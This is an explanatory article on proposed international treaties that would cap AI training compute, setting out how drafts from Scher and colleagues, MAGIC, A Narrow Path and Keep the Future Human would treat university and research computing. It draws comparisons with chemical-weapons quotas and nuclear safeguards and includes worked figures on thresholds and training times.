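# Registered research computing as a permitted activity under proposed AI treaties

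## What it means to permit research computing under a training ban

Since 2023 researchers and campaign groups have drafted several international agreements that would forbid training an AI model with more than a stated amount of computation. Training is the stage at which computers adjust a model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the model performs well on a large body of data. It takes more computation than any other stage of building a model. Most of the drafters want to keep developers from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every cognitive task, before anyone knows how to control it. None of the drafts has become law. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research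 Institute, an American non-profit. It contains fifteen articles with commentary. The researchers concede that the political will to adopt the agreement does not yet exist.

A training ban affects much ordinary science. Medical researchers train models to read scans, and computer science departments train small models to study how they work. Drafters who want to allow such work must decide how much to permit, who may do it, and what checks to require. The result is a permitted research tier, meaning research computing that an agreement allows on conditions such as an upper limit, registration and inspection.

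### Why drafters regulate computation

A rule that applies before training has to rest on something a developer can state before training, and the amount of computation is one of the few such things. Banning dangerous models would be more direct, and Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit training by what the trained system can do, but that nobody can predict this with confidence beforehand. Testing models after training comes late, because a finished model is a file that its owner can copy and a thief can steal. One copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips to run, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), so an authority would struggle to find every machine running it.

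Models trained with more computation also tend to be more capable, an empirical pattern that researchers call scaling laws. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the treaty proposals made since 2023 and found that most use training computation as an "initial filter" for models that might be risky. Other measures are harder to use. The number of parameters rises with training computation but is harder to monitor, training data quality has no standard measure, and model architecture is difficult to quantify. PauseAI, a campaign group, adds expected capabilities to its threshold but admits that they are hard to predict. Some researchers doubt that computation tracks danger well enough to base a treaty on it. This concern applies mainly to what a laboratory could build while staying under the limit.

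Then there is the hardware. Sastry and colleagues listed four properties that make it easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people:

- Authorities can detect it. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, NVIDIA's AI chip of that generation, draws more than 25 megawatts before anyone counts the cooling.
- Owners can exclude others from it. Two laboratories can use the same published algorithm at once, but they cannot use the same chip at the same moment.
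- Inspectors can count it, and every chip has a known speed.
- Few firms make it. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

A treaty confined to AI chips for data centres would also leave nearly all computers unaffected. Sastry and colleagues estimated that in 2022 these chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips produced.

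Chips are easy to count once an inspector is in the building, but finding the building is harder, especially if it is small. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports figures from the research group Epoch AI, which put the world stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Using public sources, Epoch AI identified facilities that house only about 15% of the stock. That search targeted only very large sites, and governments with sales records and powers of entry should do considerably better.

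### Units and terms

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication. The total number of FLOP that go into training measures the size of a training run. FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. The two abbreviations look almost alike and people often mix them up, but they differ as a distance differs from a speed: a slow cluster can complete a large run if its owner waits long enough. Sastry and colleagues stressed that regulators can use the two measures together, since the speed of a cluster shows whether it could train a model of a given size in a reasonable time. The relation is

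time = training total ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice.

Computing speed is usually measured in H100-equivalents, with one unit equal to the speed of one H100. Scher and colleagues put that speed at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so the same chip performs about 1,978 trillion on 8-bit numbers. To keep the unit stable, the draft multiplies speed by the length of the numbers in bits, which gives 15,824 trillion in both cases. A stricter rule applies to a run's total, which is the raw number of operations or its 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic therefore doubles the machine's speed, but each operation still counts in full toward the total.

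A cap is the amount of training computation above which an agreement prohibits a run. Some drafts add a lower, monitored threshold, above which a run may go ahead only with reporting and approval. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the cap is 10^24 FLOP and the monitored threshold is 10^22 FLOP. Registration means entering a computing site and its chips in a register, which makes the site a declared facility. Inspection means checking, in person or with instruments, that a declaration is true. Inspectors can check whether the declared chips are present and, separately, what those chips are computing. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another party's request.

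A permitted research tier can fail through leakage or diversion. Leakage happens when permitted work produces the capabilities that the cap was meant to prevent, or helps others produce them. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule. For example, a university might train a model well under the cap that turns out to be dangerous, or publish a method that lets someone else train one. Diversion happens when someone breaks the rules by moving chips or machine time from a declared, permitted use to a prohibited one.

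Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a hardware-based agreement into three problems: stopping monitored facilities from violating the agreement, bringing newly made chips into monitored facilities, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. Diversion can fall under the first or the third. A prohibited run on a registered research machine is a violation at a monitored facility, while chips removed from a registered site become undeclared chips that authorities have to find. A chip that never entered the register is a serious problem for the treaty as a whole, but it is little evidence about whether letting research continue was a mistake. Better inspection can reduce diversion but not leakage, which calls for a lower cap or limits on the research itself.

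### Admission by size, by purpose and by institution

The simplest way to let research continue is to exempt small-scale computing. An agreement can leave training runs unrestricted if they use less than a set amount of total compute, or it can exempt clusters below a set speed from registration. Scholefield and colleagues found that the lowest thresholds for runs in treaty proposals range from 10^21 FLOP, in a draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10^25 FLOP, in PauseAI's. Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, small runs need no approval, and clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, need no registration.

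Admitting research computing by size appeals to scientists because no official has to decide whether a project is worthwhile or whether its author counts as a researcher. It is also partly a concession to the limits of policing, since a rule that covered every laboratory workstation would be unenforceable as well as unpopular. Scher and colleagues expect that authorities would easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

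How much room this leaves for universities depends on the compute cap. Sastry and colleagues recommended in 2024 that regulation of computing should exclude small-scale use. They said no university laboratory would operate at 10^26 FLOP, the level then in American rules, because renting that much computing would cost at least $100 million. Their inputs (an H100 at about $5.60 an hour, running at 30% of peak) give a cost closer to $520 million, and about $5 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP. That is a lot for a department, but a national research programme could fund it, and rental prices change. Their cost argument therefore does not apply to treaty drafts with caps a hundred times lower.

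Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, however little computing it uses. A group with a dozen chips could be exempt from registration, but its research could still be forbidden.

An agreement can permit computing by purpose through carve-outs, which are exceptions for named activities that it would otherwise restrict. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the technical body that runs the agreement authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the body's head considers safe. These carve-outs can also permit supervised runs above the cap. A separate article allows and encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, as long as the research does not advance general cognitive capabilities.

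The proviso is hard to apply because somebody has to judge whether a model for reading scientific papers is a tool for chemists or a step towards a more capable general system, and counting operations will not settle that. A scientific purpose is also not always a reason for leniency. Sastry and colleagues pointed to the American executive order of 2023, since revoked, which required reports on most models only above 10^26 operations but set the threshold at 10^23 for models trained on biological sequence data, because such models might help to design biological weapons. Sorting research by purpose may therefore lead to stricter rules for some sciences than for chatbots. AlphaFold 2, the protein-folding model that became the standard example of beneficial scientific AI, took less than 10^23 operations to train, so it would have fallen below even the lower threshold.

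Admission by institution gives permission to a named laboratory or a class of user. Several drafts contain something like this, but for far larger institutions than a university department. Scholefield and colleagues describe Tolga Bilge's proposal for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, an international body that alone could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, with an absolute prohibition at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Miotti and Wasil proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium with a similar monopoly above 10^24 FLOP.

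An academic exemption might let accredited universities train up to a higher limit than companies, or register their machines on lighter terms. Few drafts, if any, create such a class; most rely on size and purpose. Under the text by Scher and colleagues, a university with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one building must register them as a company would, and the same cap applies to both. Their definition of a cluster that must be registered gives "every supercomputer" as an example. Their plan for locating chips mentions universities and other research organisations only as places to look. They note that data on academic purchases of AI hardware will be readily available to domestic authorities, and they list research organisations among the targets of later supply-chain investigations.

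These drafts permit an academic project if it is small enough or if its purpose is on the list of permitted purposes. There is a fair case for leaving academic status out of the criteria. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP is no safer when a university trains it, and special treatment for academic users would give companies and governments a reason to place their work inside universities. But universities publish more and earn less from any particular model, which might make them easier to supervise.

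### Sixteen chips and ten thousand

Training times show how limiting a cluster differs from limiting a run. Suppose that chips train with 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. Each H100-equivalent then performs about 989 trillion operations per second, half of its 8-bit peak. Sixteen of them perform 1.58 × 10^16 per second, and a research supercomputer with 10,000 performs 9.89 × 10^18. The times below are each training total divided by these speeds. Scher and colleagues publish the values for 10^22 and 10^24, and the rest follow from the same formula.

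| Training total | 16 H100-equivalents | 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 7.3 days | 17 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 28 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 20 years | 12 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2,000 years | 3.2 years |

With 16-bit arithmetic and the 30% utilisation that Sastry and colleagues used, every time in the table would be about 3.3 times as long. Sixteen chips would then need more than six years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and the supercomputer just under four days. Faster chips would not change the table, because it gives cluster sizes in H100-equivalents, but each cluster would contain fewer physical chips.

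For the small cluster, the limit on speed also largely limits training. Its owner can pass 10^22 FLOP in about a week without telling anyone, but would have to run all 16 chips continuously for two years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly for this reason. Such a cluster does not need close monitoring as long as its owner does not join it to others, which the draft forbids.

The supercomputer, by contrast, could complete about 310 training runs of 10^24 FLOP in a year of continuous operation. One run would take about 0.3% of the year, so the operators could devote more than 99% of the machine's time to approved science and still break the cap. Raising the cap to 10^25 FLOP would change little, since a run of that size would take about twelve days, or 3% of the year. The machine's speed would become a real obstacle to violations only with a cap near 10^27 FLOP, a thousand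 times the cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues, where a single run would occupy the whole machine for more than three years.

Registering a large machine does not limit what its users train on it. The register records where the machine is, who is responsible for it and how many chips it holds, and a prohibited training run changes none of these. An inspector who counted 10,000 chips on Friday afternoon could find them all in place on Monday morning, even if they had been used for a 10^24 FLOP run over the weekend. An agreement that permits research machines of this size therefore has to check how they are used, as well as that they exist. Scher and colleagues require continuous verification of what the chips in declared facilities are doing, and require the operator to switch the chips off where verification cannot give enough assurance.

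## Earlier treaties that allow registered research with dangerous materials

Governments have at least twice banned a weapon but allowed research on the same materials to continue under international inspection, with nerve agents and with plutonium. Drafters of AI treaties cite both precedents. The chemical rules are the closer model for a permitted research tier because they include a quota.

### A quota for nerve agents

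The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out its inspections. The OPCW's edition of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* defines a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or research, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A warehouse full of sarin would count as a weapon even if a government called it a research stock, because the quantity would be too large for research.

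Part VI of the convention's Verification Annex has stricter rules for Schedule 1, the list of the most dangerous chemicals, which includes sarin and mustard gas. A state may make, hold or use these only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, where "protective" means developing defences against chemical weapons. It may hold no more than one tonne in total at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne a year, whether by making the chemicals, receiving them from another state or withdrawing them from old weapons stocks. One tonne is very little by military standards. Eight states have declared a combined 72,304 tonnes of the two main categories of chemical weapons, according to the OPCW (2025).

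Production limits differ by type of site:

| Site | Permitted purposes | Yearly limit | Declared and inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility, one per state | All four | The national ceiling of 1 tonne | Yes |
| One further facility | Protective | 10 kg | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | More than 100 g, up to 10 kg each | Yes |
| Laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g each | No |

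The annex also restricts the equipment in the single small-scale facility, which slows down anyone who ignores the quota. Each reaction vessel may hold at most 100 litres, vessels larger than 5 litres may hold at most 500 litres in total, and the production lines must not be set up to run continuously.

The exemption for laboratories covers up to a hundred grams of nerve agent, which could kill many people but is far too little to supply an army. Ten thousand laboratories would each have to make the maximum to produce a tonne in total. Protective work, the kind closest to a weapons programme, is not exempt at any quantity.

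A government that wants to open a declared facility must send the OPCW its location and a detailed technical description at least 180 days before work begins, and sign an agreement on how inspections will run. It must then declare planned production at least 90 days before each year starts and, within 90 days of the year's end, declare what the facility made, used and stored. Inspectors visit the site and can monitor it with instruments. At the single small-scale facility, they check the declared quantities against the one-tonne ceiling. At the other declared facilities, they also check that nobody is making undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals or diverting declared ones, and that the amounts match the stated need.

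Transfers abroad require 30 days' notice from both governments, and the recipient may not pass the chemical on to a third state. Member states soon found the notice period too strict for medical and diagnostic uses of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, so since 1999 governments have been able to send up to 5 milligrams for those uses without the 30-day wait.

Twenty-four states had 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities between them at the end of 2024. Inspectors visited 11 of these that year and spent about 21 inspector-days on each, compared with about eight at an ordinary chemical plant. They inspected Britain's facility, at the Porton Down defence laboratory, in 2023, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2023 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Governments mostly file their declarations on time. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024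 and 2025* (2026) lists 24 states that filed Schedule 1 plans for 2026, three of them late.

Transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals are much easier to track because few sites handle them. Of the 29 transfers declared for 2023, the sender and the recipient both reported 28. The OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of 807 larger transfers of less dangerous chemicals, which thousands of plants handle. Most of these discrepancies are probably clerical, but they show how records can disagree when many firms keep them, even for goods that anyone can weigh. An AI treaty that registered every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have far more than 28 sites to follow.

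These figures describe declared facilities. A state that wanted to cheat would presumably build somewhere else. The convention provides for challenge inspections in such cases, though no member requested one in 2024.

### Research reactors and the significant quantity

Nuclear law has no equivalent of the one-tonne ceiling. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies through accounting and inspections. These states may still run research reactors, which supply neutrons for experiments and make medical isotopes. Some of these reactors use highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in bombs.

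A state declares a research reactor, gives the IAEA its design and keeps accounts of the fuel. Inspectors compare the accounts with the fuel they find, and use seals and cameras between visits. *IAEA safeguards* (2022), in the *IAEA Bulletin*, lists research reactors among the places inspectors visit, sometimes at very short notice.

The IAEA plans these checks around the "significant quantity", defined as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded" (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). The figure is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures differ from critical masses because they allow for losses in manufacture. They set how large a loss inspectors must be able to detect, and a state may hold many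 significant quantities under safeguards.

States with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual inspection procedures. The original version let a state qualify while it was planning a reactor, and gave inspectors little means of checking that it still qualified. In 2005 the IAEA's board revised the standard text to exclude any state with an existing or planned facility, require an initial report on nuclear material and restore the right to inspect. But in June 2020, 31 states still used the old version and 63 used the new one, according to the Japanese newsletter 核物質管理センターニュース (2022). An exemption for small users is hard to tighten later if each beneficiary has to consent.

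Nuclear safeguards can also cover research. A protocol between Britain and the IAEA, published by the UK government (2024), requires Britain to describe certain research on the nuclear fuel cycle and give its location. The standard version of this protocol for states without nuclear weapons covers such research even when it uses no nuclear material. These protocols require states to declare the research, whereas Scher and colleagues would ban some kinds of AI research outright.

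### CIRUS and the 1974 test

The best-known failure of a promise to do only peaceful research involved CIRUS, an Indian reactor. Canada agreed in 1956 to supply the reactor, and the United States provided its heavy water. It started up at Trombay, near Mumbai, in 1960, with a thermal power of 40 megawatts. A reactor of this kind makes roughly a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, so in a good year CIRUS could produce about one significant quantity. India separated plutonium from the spent fuel and used it in the nuclear device it exploded on 18 May 1974.

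No international safeguards applied to the reactor. The IAEA did not exist when Canada and India signed their agreement, and India never joined the NPT. India had promised both suppliers that it would use what they provided only for peaceful purposes, but neither agreement gave inspectors the right to check. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and maintained that it had kept its promise. Canada rejected this and ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on stricter terms of sale.

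CIRUS is evidence that an AI treaty should not allow research on the strength of a promise of good purpose alone. It provides little evidence about how an inspected research facility would perform, since nobody inspected this one. The dispute over the word "peaceful" is relevant to any exemption for beneficial AI, because users can define the permitted purpose themselves if the parties have not defined it.

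India is still outside the NPT. In 2024, India, Israel and Pakistan each had a safeguards agreement that covered only specified items, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The IAEA concluded that the items under safeguards in these countries remained in peaceful use, but this conclusion does not cover anything else they own.

### What the AI drafts borrow

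The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which sets the same cap and monitored threshold as the draft by Scher and colleagues. In the notes, the drafters are fairly open about what they took from earlier agreements. They describe their provisions as "grounded in historical precedent" and add that they are not experts in international law.

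Their proposed agency borrows its structure from the OPCW, with a conference of all parties, an executive council and a technical secretariat under a director-general. They note that the NPT could rely on the IAEA, which already existed, while an AI treaty would have to create its own inspectorate. The NPT also left the details of inspection to separate agreements between each state and the IAEA, and they expect the numbers in an AI treaty to end up in annexes. They take from the NPT's preamble the idea that members should share in the benefits of peaceful use.

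The drafters also mention the NPT's failures. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. The world has so far survived these four extra nuclear powers, but the annotated draft treats a single superintelligence built outside the treaty as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. If that is right, an AI treaty needs a much better record than the NPT's, and copying the NPT's mechanisms would not be enough.

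The tiers in the AI draft also resemble the chemical ones, although the notes on its training limits cite naval and nuclear arms treaties rather than the chemical one. But the chemical ceiling applies to everything a state holds, while the AI cap applies to each training run, so a country could train many models just below the cap.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Inspectors can count chips much as they count fuel rods, but they cannot tell from a count what the chips have computed. Nerve agent usually leaves traces in a vessel that has held it, and a reactor's fuel changes in ways that inspectors can measure. A training run leaves no such trace on a chip. It may leave logs and model files, but the operator controls these and can delete them. Computing therefore has no direct counterpart to the chemical inspectors' main method, which is to compare what went in with what came out and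 what remains.

Inspectors would also have less time to detect a violation of an AI treaty. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of plutonium within about one month if it is separated and three months if it is in spent fuel, because turning either into a weapon takes time. CIRUS needed about a year to produce a significant quantity. A large research supercomputer could exceed the AI cap in just over a day, and annual declarations and occasional visits would miss this.

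A quota also works only if harm depends on quantity. A laboratory that makes 100 grams of sarin has less after each experiment, but one that trains a dangerous model can copy it as often as it likes. Japan finished removing the highly enriched uranium from the University of Tokyo's Yayoi research reactor in March 2022, as Hiroshima for Peace reports. No authority could recall every copy of a model that a university had already published.

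The thresholds for AI are less settled than those for nuclear and chemical materials. The significant quantity is based on the physics of a bomb, and the toxicity of sarin does not change. The annotated AI draft calls many of its thresholds best guesses, and Scher and colleagues expect models trained with a fixed amount of computation to become more capable as algorithms improve. An AI cap would therefore need frequent revision. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a poor model for this, because its members first amended its lists of chemicals in 2019, 22 years after it took effect, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). In an emergency, the annotated draft would let the director-general change a threshold immediately for up to thirty days, after which the executive council would have to agree.

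The nuclear comparison also has a political weakness. The NPT's five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, accept inspection only at selected facilities and under voluntary agreements. Inspections under an AI treaty would have to be most thorough in those two countries, because they lead AI development. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent because it applies the same rules to every member, and the United States and China both declare Schedule 1 facilities.

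The limit on vessel size may be the chemical rule that transfers best to AI. It restricts how fast a facility can produce chemicals, which gives inspectors more time to notice a violation. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on the computing speed of each research cluster. With 100 H100-equivalents, under the same assumptions as before, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take nearly four months, so a monthly inspection could interrupt it. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no such limit for declared facilities. A cluster's speed would be easier to verify than what its chips are computing, but a limit would deny researchers the large machines some permitted projects need.

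## Compute caps and the research they left free, 2023 to mid-2025

Six proposals for limiting AI training worldwide appeared between October 2023 and June 2025, before the draft by Scher and colleagues. Five of them would ban training above a fixed amount of computation, and the highest of these caps is a thousand times the lowest. Few university groups could afford a training run near even the lowest cap. The threshold for oversight matters more to universities, and one proposal sets it low enough to cover a doctoral project.

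### A monopoly laboratory and a draft treaty

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition but usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Member states would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP outside the consortium. National rules would require closer monitoring, reports and regular audits for runs above a lower "Frontier Threshold", which the proposal does not quantify.

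At first nobody would have to register a computer. Cloud companies would refuse to host training runs above the cap. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that this needs no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' runs. Later, members would restrict the supply of AI chips and might keep a directory of them. Governments would check each other's enforcement, a role Hausenloy and colleagues compare to that of an IAEA for AI.

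These arrangements are better suited to companies than to universities. Almost all AI companies work with a cloud provider, but many universities own their clusters, so no outside firm can refuse to run their computing jobs. The proposal has no clause on universities. It predicts that narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would be unaffected.

In the same month, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) described the tiers more fully. The consortium would not regulate anything below a "danger threshold". Between that threshold and the cap, a developer would have to convince a certified regulator that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. Miotti took this burden of proof from industries such as nuclear power, where an operator must show that a plant is safe before running it. For example, a developer might show that it understands how its system reaches conclusions,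 or that bypassing the system's safeguards would cost more than $100,000.

Miotti offers these only as illustrations and concedes that AI experts do not know how to show safety in this sense. If that is right, the middle tier would stay closed to everyone, including universities, until someone worked out what evidence to submit.

The draft treaty text followed in November. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), on which Akash Wasil also worked, kept the cap at 10^24 FLOP and set the danger threshold at 10^21. On the assumptions used earlier for training times, a single H100 would reach the danger threshold in about twelve days, and the run would cost about $5,000 at the 2024 rental price that Sastry and colleagues used. Anyone who develops or uses a system above that threshold would have to show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as probabilistic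 risk assessments and third-party audits. For a doctoral project, the audit could easily cost more than the computing.

The draft treaty would have states prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of systems above the cap, as well as their training. Read strictly, this would stop a university from keeping a copy of a larger model that a company had already released, even to study how it works or why it fails. Researchers who examine finished models but train none would then lose access to the ones that matter most for their work.

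Under the draft, governments would report the amount and location of "large concentrations" of advanced chips to international authorities. The draft does not define "large", so a government could not tell from the text whether to report a university cluster. It also has no clause on research or academic users. The reporting is supposed to allow verification at declared sites and help reveal secret ones, but the parties would still have to negotiate access for independent investigators and agree on a verification agency.

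Members would review the thresholds at least once a year, and Miotti expected them to fall as algorithms improved. Each cut to the danger threshold would bring more academic work under regulation.

### What an exempt laboratory would offer universities

Hausenloy and colleagues would exempt only one laboratory from the cap, a consortium they compare to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France. Both concentrate equipment that no university could build. An academic who wanted to work above the cap would apply to join the consortium. It would select staff by expertise and security checks and try to represent many countries.

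In some versions, outsiders could also use a "compute bank", a central stock of computing power that they reach remotely while the operator monitors their use. This is the closest either 2023 proposal comes to a permitted research tier for work that needs large machines. It appears only in a footnote but deserves more attention, because chips would be much harder to divert if universities never held them, and the operator would see every job before running it. The footnote gives no limit on the size of outside projects and doesn't explain who would choose among them. It does assign a research agenda to safety researchers outside the consortium: how models work internally, formal proofs that a system stays within bounds, and how to give AI the right values.

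Universities would also receive some of the results. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first outputs to be narrow scientific systems that extend AlphaFold's capabilities. The consortium would share these systems with all members after checking that they were safe.

But unlike CERN, whose physicists publish their findings, the consortium would vet its research before showing it even to scientists from member states. Staff would sign non-disclosure agreements backed by prison sentences, accept monitoring of their private lives, and agree not to work on similar projects after leaving. An academic who joined could find it hard to return to a university post. The research would be kept secret because the consortium might look for ways to get the same capability out of a smaller model. If such a method became public, others could use it to make the largest models even stronger.

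The authors accept that centralisation could be inefficient and that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. As a compromise, they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though more sites would be harder to secure. Most universities still could not repeat experiments above the cap, so they would have to take the consortium's findings about the most capable systems largely on trust.

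The usual argument for a cap also counts against the exemption. If nobody knows how to control a sufficiently capable AI, it should not matter who builds one. Guards and isolated networks can stop thieves, but they may not contain the system. Hausenloy and colleagues reply, in effect, that the consortium would go slowly. It would start with models no more capable than existing ones, try to make them provably safe, and build stronger ones only if that succeeded. This is a reasonable answer as long as the laboratory keeps to it, but the member states would be funding the laboratory and waiting for the economic benefits, and they might become impatient. The exemption is easier to defend for studying existing large models than for training more capable ones.

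The draft treaty proposes an agency that would research very powerful systems and could lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that people could build human-level AI safely. But the text does not exempt the agency from the cap, so the evidence would presumably have to come from smaller models.

A later proposal, *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, builds on the consortium but also gives an international organisation control over computing resources. The organisation would at first make decisions in a similar way to the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries pooled control of two strategic industries in the 1950s. Under such a body, a university's access to large machines would depend on how much computing time it could obtain from the shared supply.

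### A Narrow Path and its licences

In 2024 Miotti and several co-authors published *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan for governments. According to a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, the cap in the 2025 edition is 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the cap in his 2023 papers, and developers need a licence from 10^25 FLOP. Briefs for lawmakers by ControlAI, Miotti's campaign group, also give 10^25 FLOP as the threshold for a training licence. Applicants would have to submit detailed plans for reducing risk, according to another ControlAI brief.

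The training licence applies to any developer above the threshold, with no separate threshold for academic users. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $52 million at the 2024 rental price, so the licence would affect almost no university.

The plan also limits the speed of clusters, the AI equivalent of limiting the size of a chemical vessel. Koopmanschap and Barten put the licensing level at 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 100 H100-equivalents, and the ceiling at 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 10,000. A cluster just below the licensing level would cost roughly $3 million at the chip price in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and many university clusters are smaller.

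The speed limits make the training limits easier to enforce. A cluster at the speed ceiling would need just over three years to reach the 10^27 training cap, as would a cluster at the licensing level to reach 10^25. Anyone using a single legal cluster to exceed a training limit would therefore have to run it for years, which gives inspectors many chances to notice. The 2023 draft treaty has no speed limit, so inspectors could have far less time.

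Universities would have more trouble with the "Application License", another of the three licences Koopmanschap and Barten describe. It applies to any modification that increases a model's capabilities, however little computation it uses. Academic groups rarely train large models from scratch, but they often try to improve released ones. A group that did this with a few chips might need a licence, while another group could spend millions of dollars training a new model and stay below the training threshold.

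The plan would use a registry of chip locations and reports of computing use. Cloud companies would check who their customers are, and a regulator would approve large runs in advance. Koopmanschap and Barten also list on-site inspectors as part of the plan, but not challenge inspections.

Most of the power would lie with national regulators, who could shut down a training run or a whole project and permanently revoke a developer's licence. Under the plan, these regulators should be independent of political decisions. According to a published critique of the plan's assumptions about China, that independence is vulnerable to capture, meaning that the organisations a regulator supervises, or officials who depend on those organisations, end up steering it. Local pressure is an obvious risk, since a city government that has paid for a computing centre and wants AI firms to move there has good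 reason to ask the regulator for leniency.

The concern also applies outside China, and to research machines in particular. A regional supercomputer usually serves both local universities and local companies, and closing it would be unpopular with both. Pressure is most likely to work where an official has to use judgement, for example in deciding whether a change makes a model more capable or whether a risk plan is good enough, and should work less well where the official only has to count chips.

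Local officials would find it hard to influence the satellite surveillance that Koopmanschap and Barten list among the plan's measures, because a foreign government can use satellites without anyone's permission. Satellites can find buildings, but they do not help when a regulator licenses a known facility and then ignores what its users train. Without challenge inspections, other countries would have no quick way to test their suspicions. Inspectors from an international body would protect against regulatory capture better than a legal guarantee of independence.

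The blogger starship006 (2024) objected instead that the conditions the plan is meant to satisfy are fairly costly and that the policies needed to achieve them would probably be unpopular. One condition is that no AI should improve another AI. Read broadly, this would cover methods academic groups use every day, such as having one model write or grade training examples for another.

### Keep the Future Human

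Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, first published his proposal in November 2023 and revised it in 2025 as *Keep the Future Human*. He argues for global limits on the computation used to train and run AI. Koopmanschap and Barten give the figures as a cap of 10^27 FLOP, with licensing from 10^25. These match *A Narrow Path*, but the speed limits are ten times higher, with licensing from 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100-equivalents) and a ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000). All these thresholds are the same for universities.

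A university could therefore own a cluster worth around $30 million without a licence. The drawback is that the limit on a cluster's speed does less to restrict training size. A cluster just below the licensing level would need less than four months to reach 10^25 FLOP, compared with three years in *A Narrow Path*.

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* counts computation more strictly than the other proposals do. Its appendices define a model's training compute as all the computation that contributed to the model, including data preparation, the original training and any later fine-tuning. If an input came from another AI model, the computation behind that model counts too, and so on back through earlier models to the point where a person significantly changed the material.

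This matters much more to a university than the cap does. Suppose a department takes a released model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and uses another 10^20 FLOP to adapt it to read medical records. The adapted model's total is slightly above 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so it falls in the licensed band, even though the department added only a tiny fraction of the computation. A large model's total would also count toward that of a small model trained on text the large model generated, unless people had substantially reworked the text.

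The rule closes a gap, because a model can gain much of its ability from a larger one with little computation, and a count that restarts with each project would miss this. But the rule most affects people who adapt existing models, and they do most academic AI research. It would also be awkward to apply, because the department would need to know how much computation went into the original model, and companies do not always publish that.

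*Keep the Future Human* would rely more on chips than on inspectors for enforcement. Its proposals include chips that can prove which code, data and amount of computation produced a model, and chips that perform only a licensed amount of training before they need new permission. Koopmanschap and Barten find that the plan also includes developer licences and a registry of chip locations, but no on-site inspectors or measures to search for undeclared facilities.

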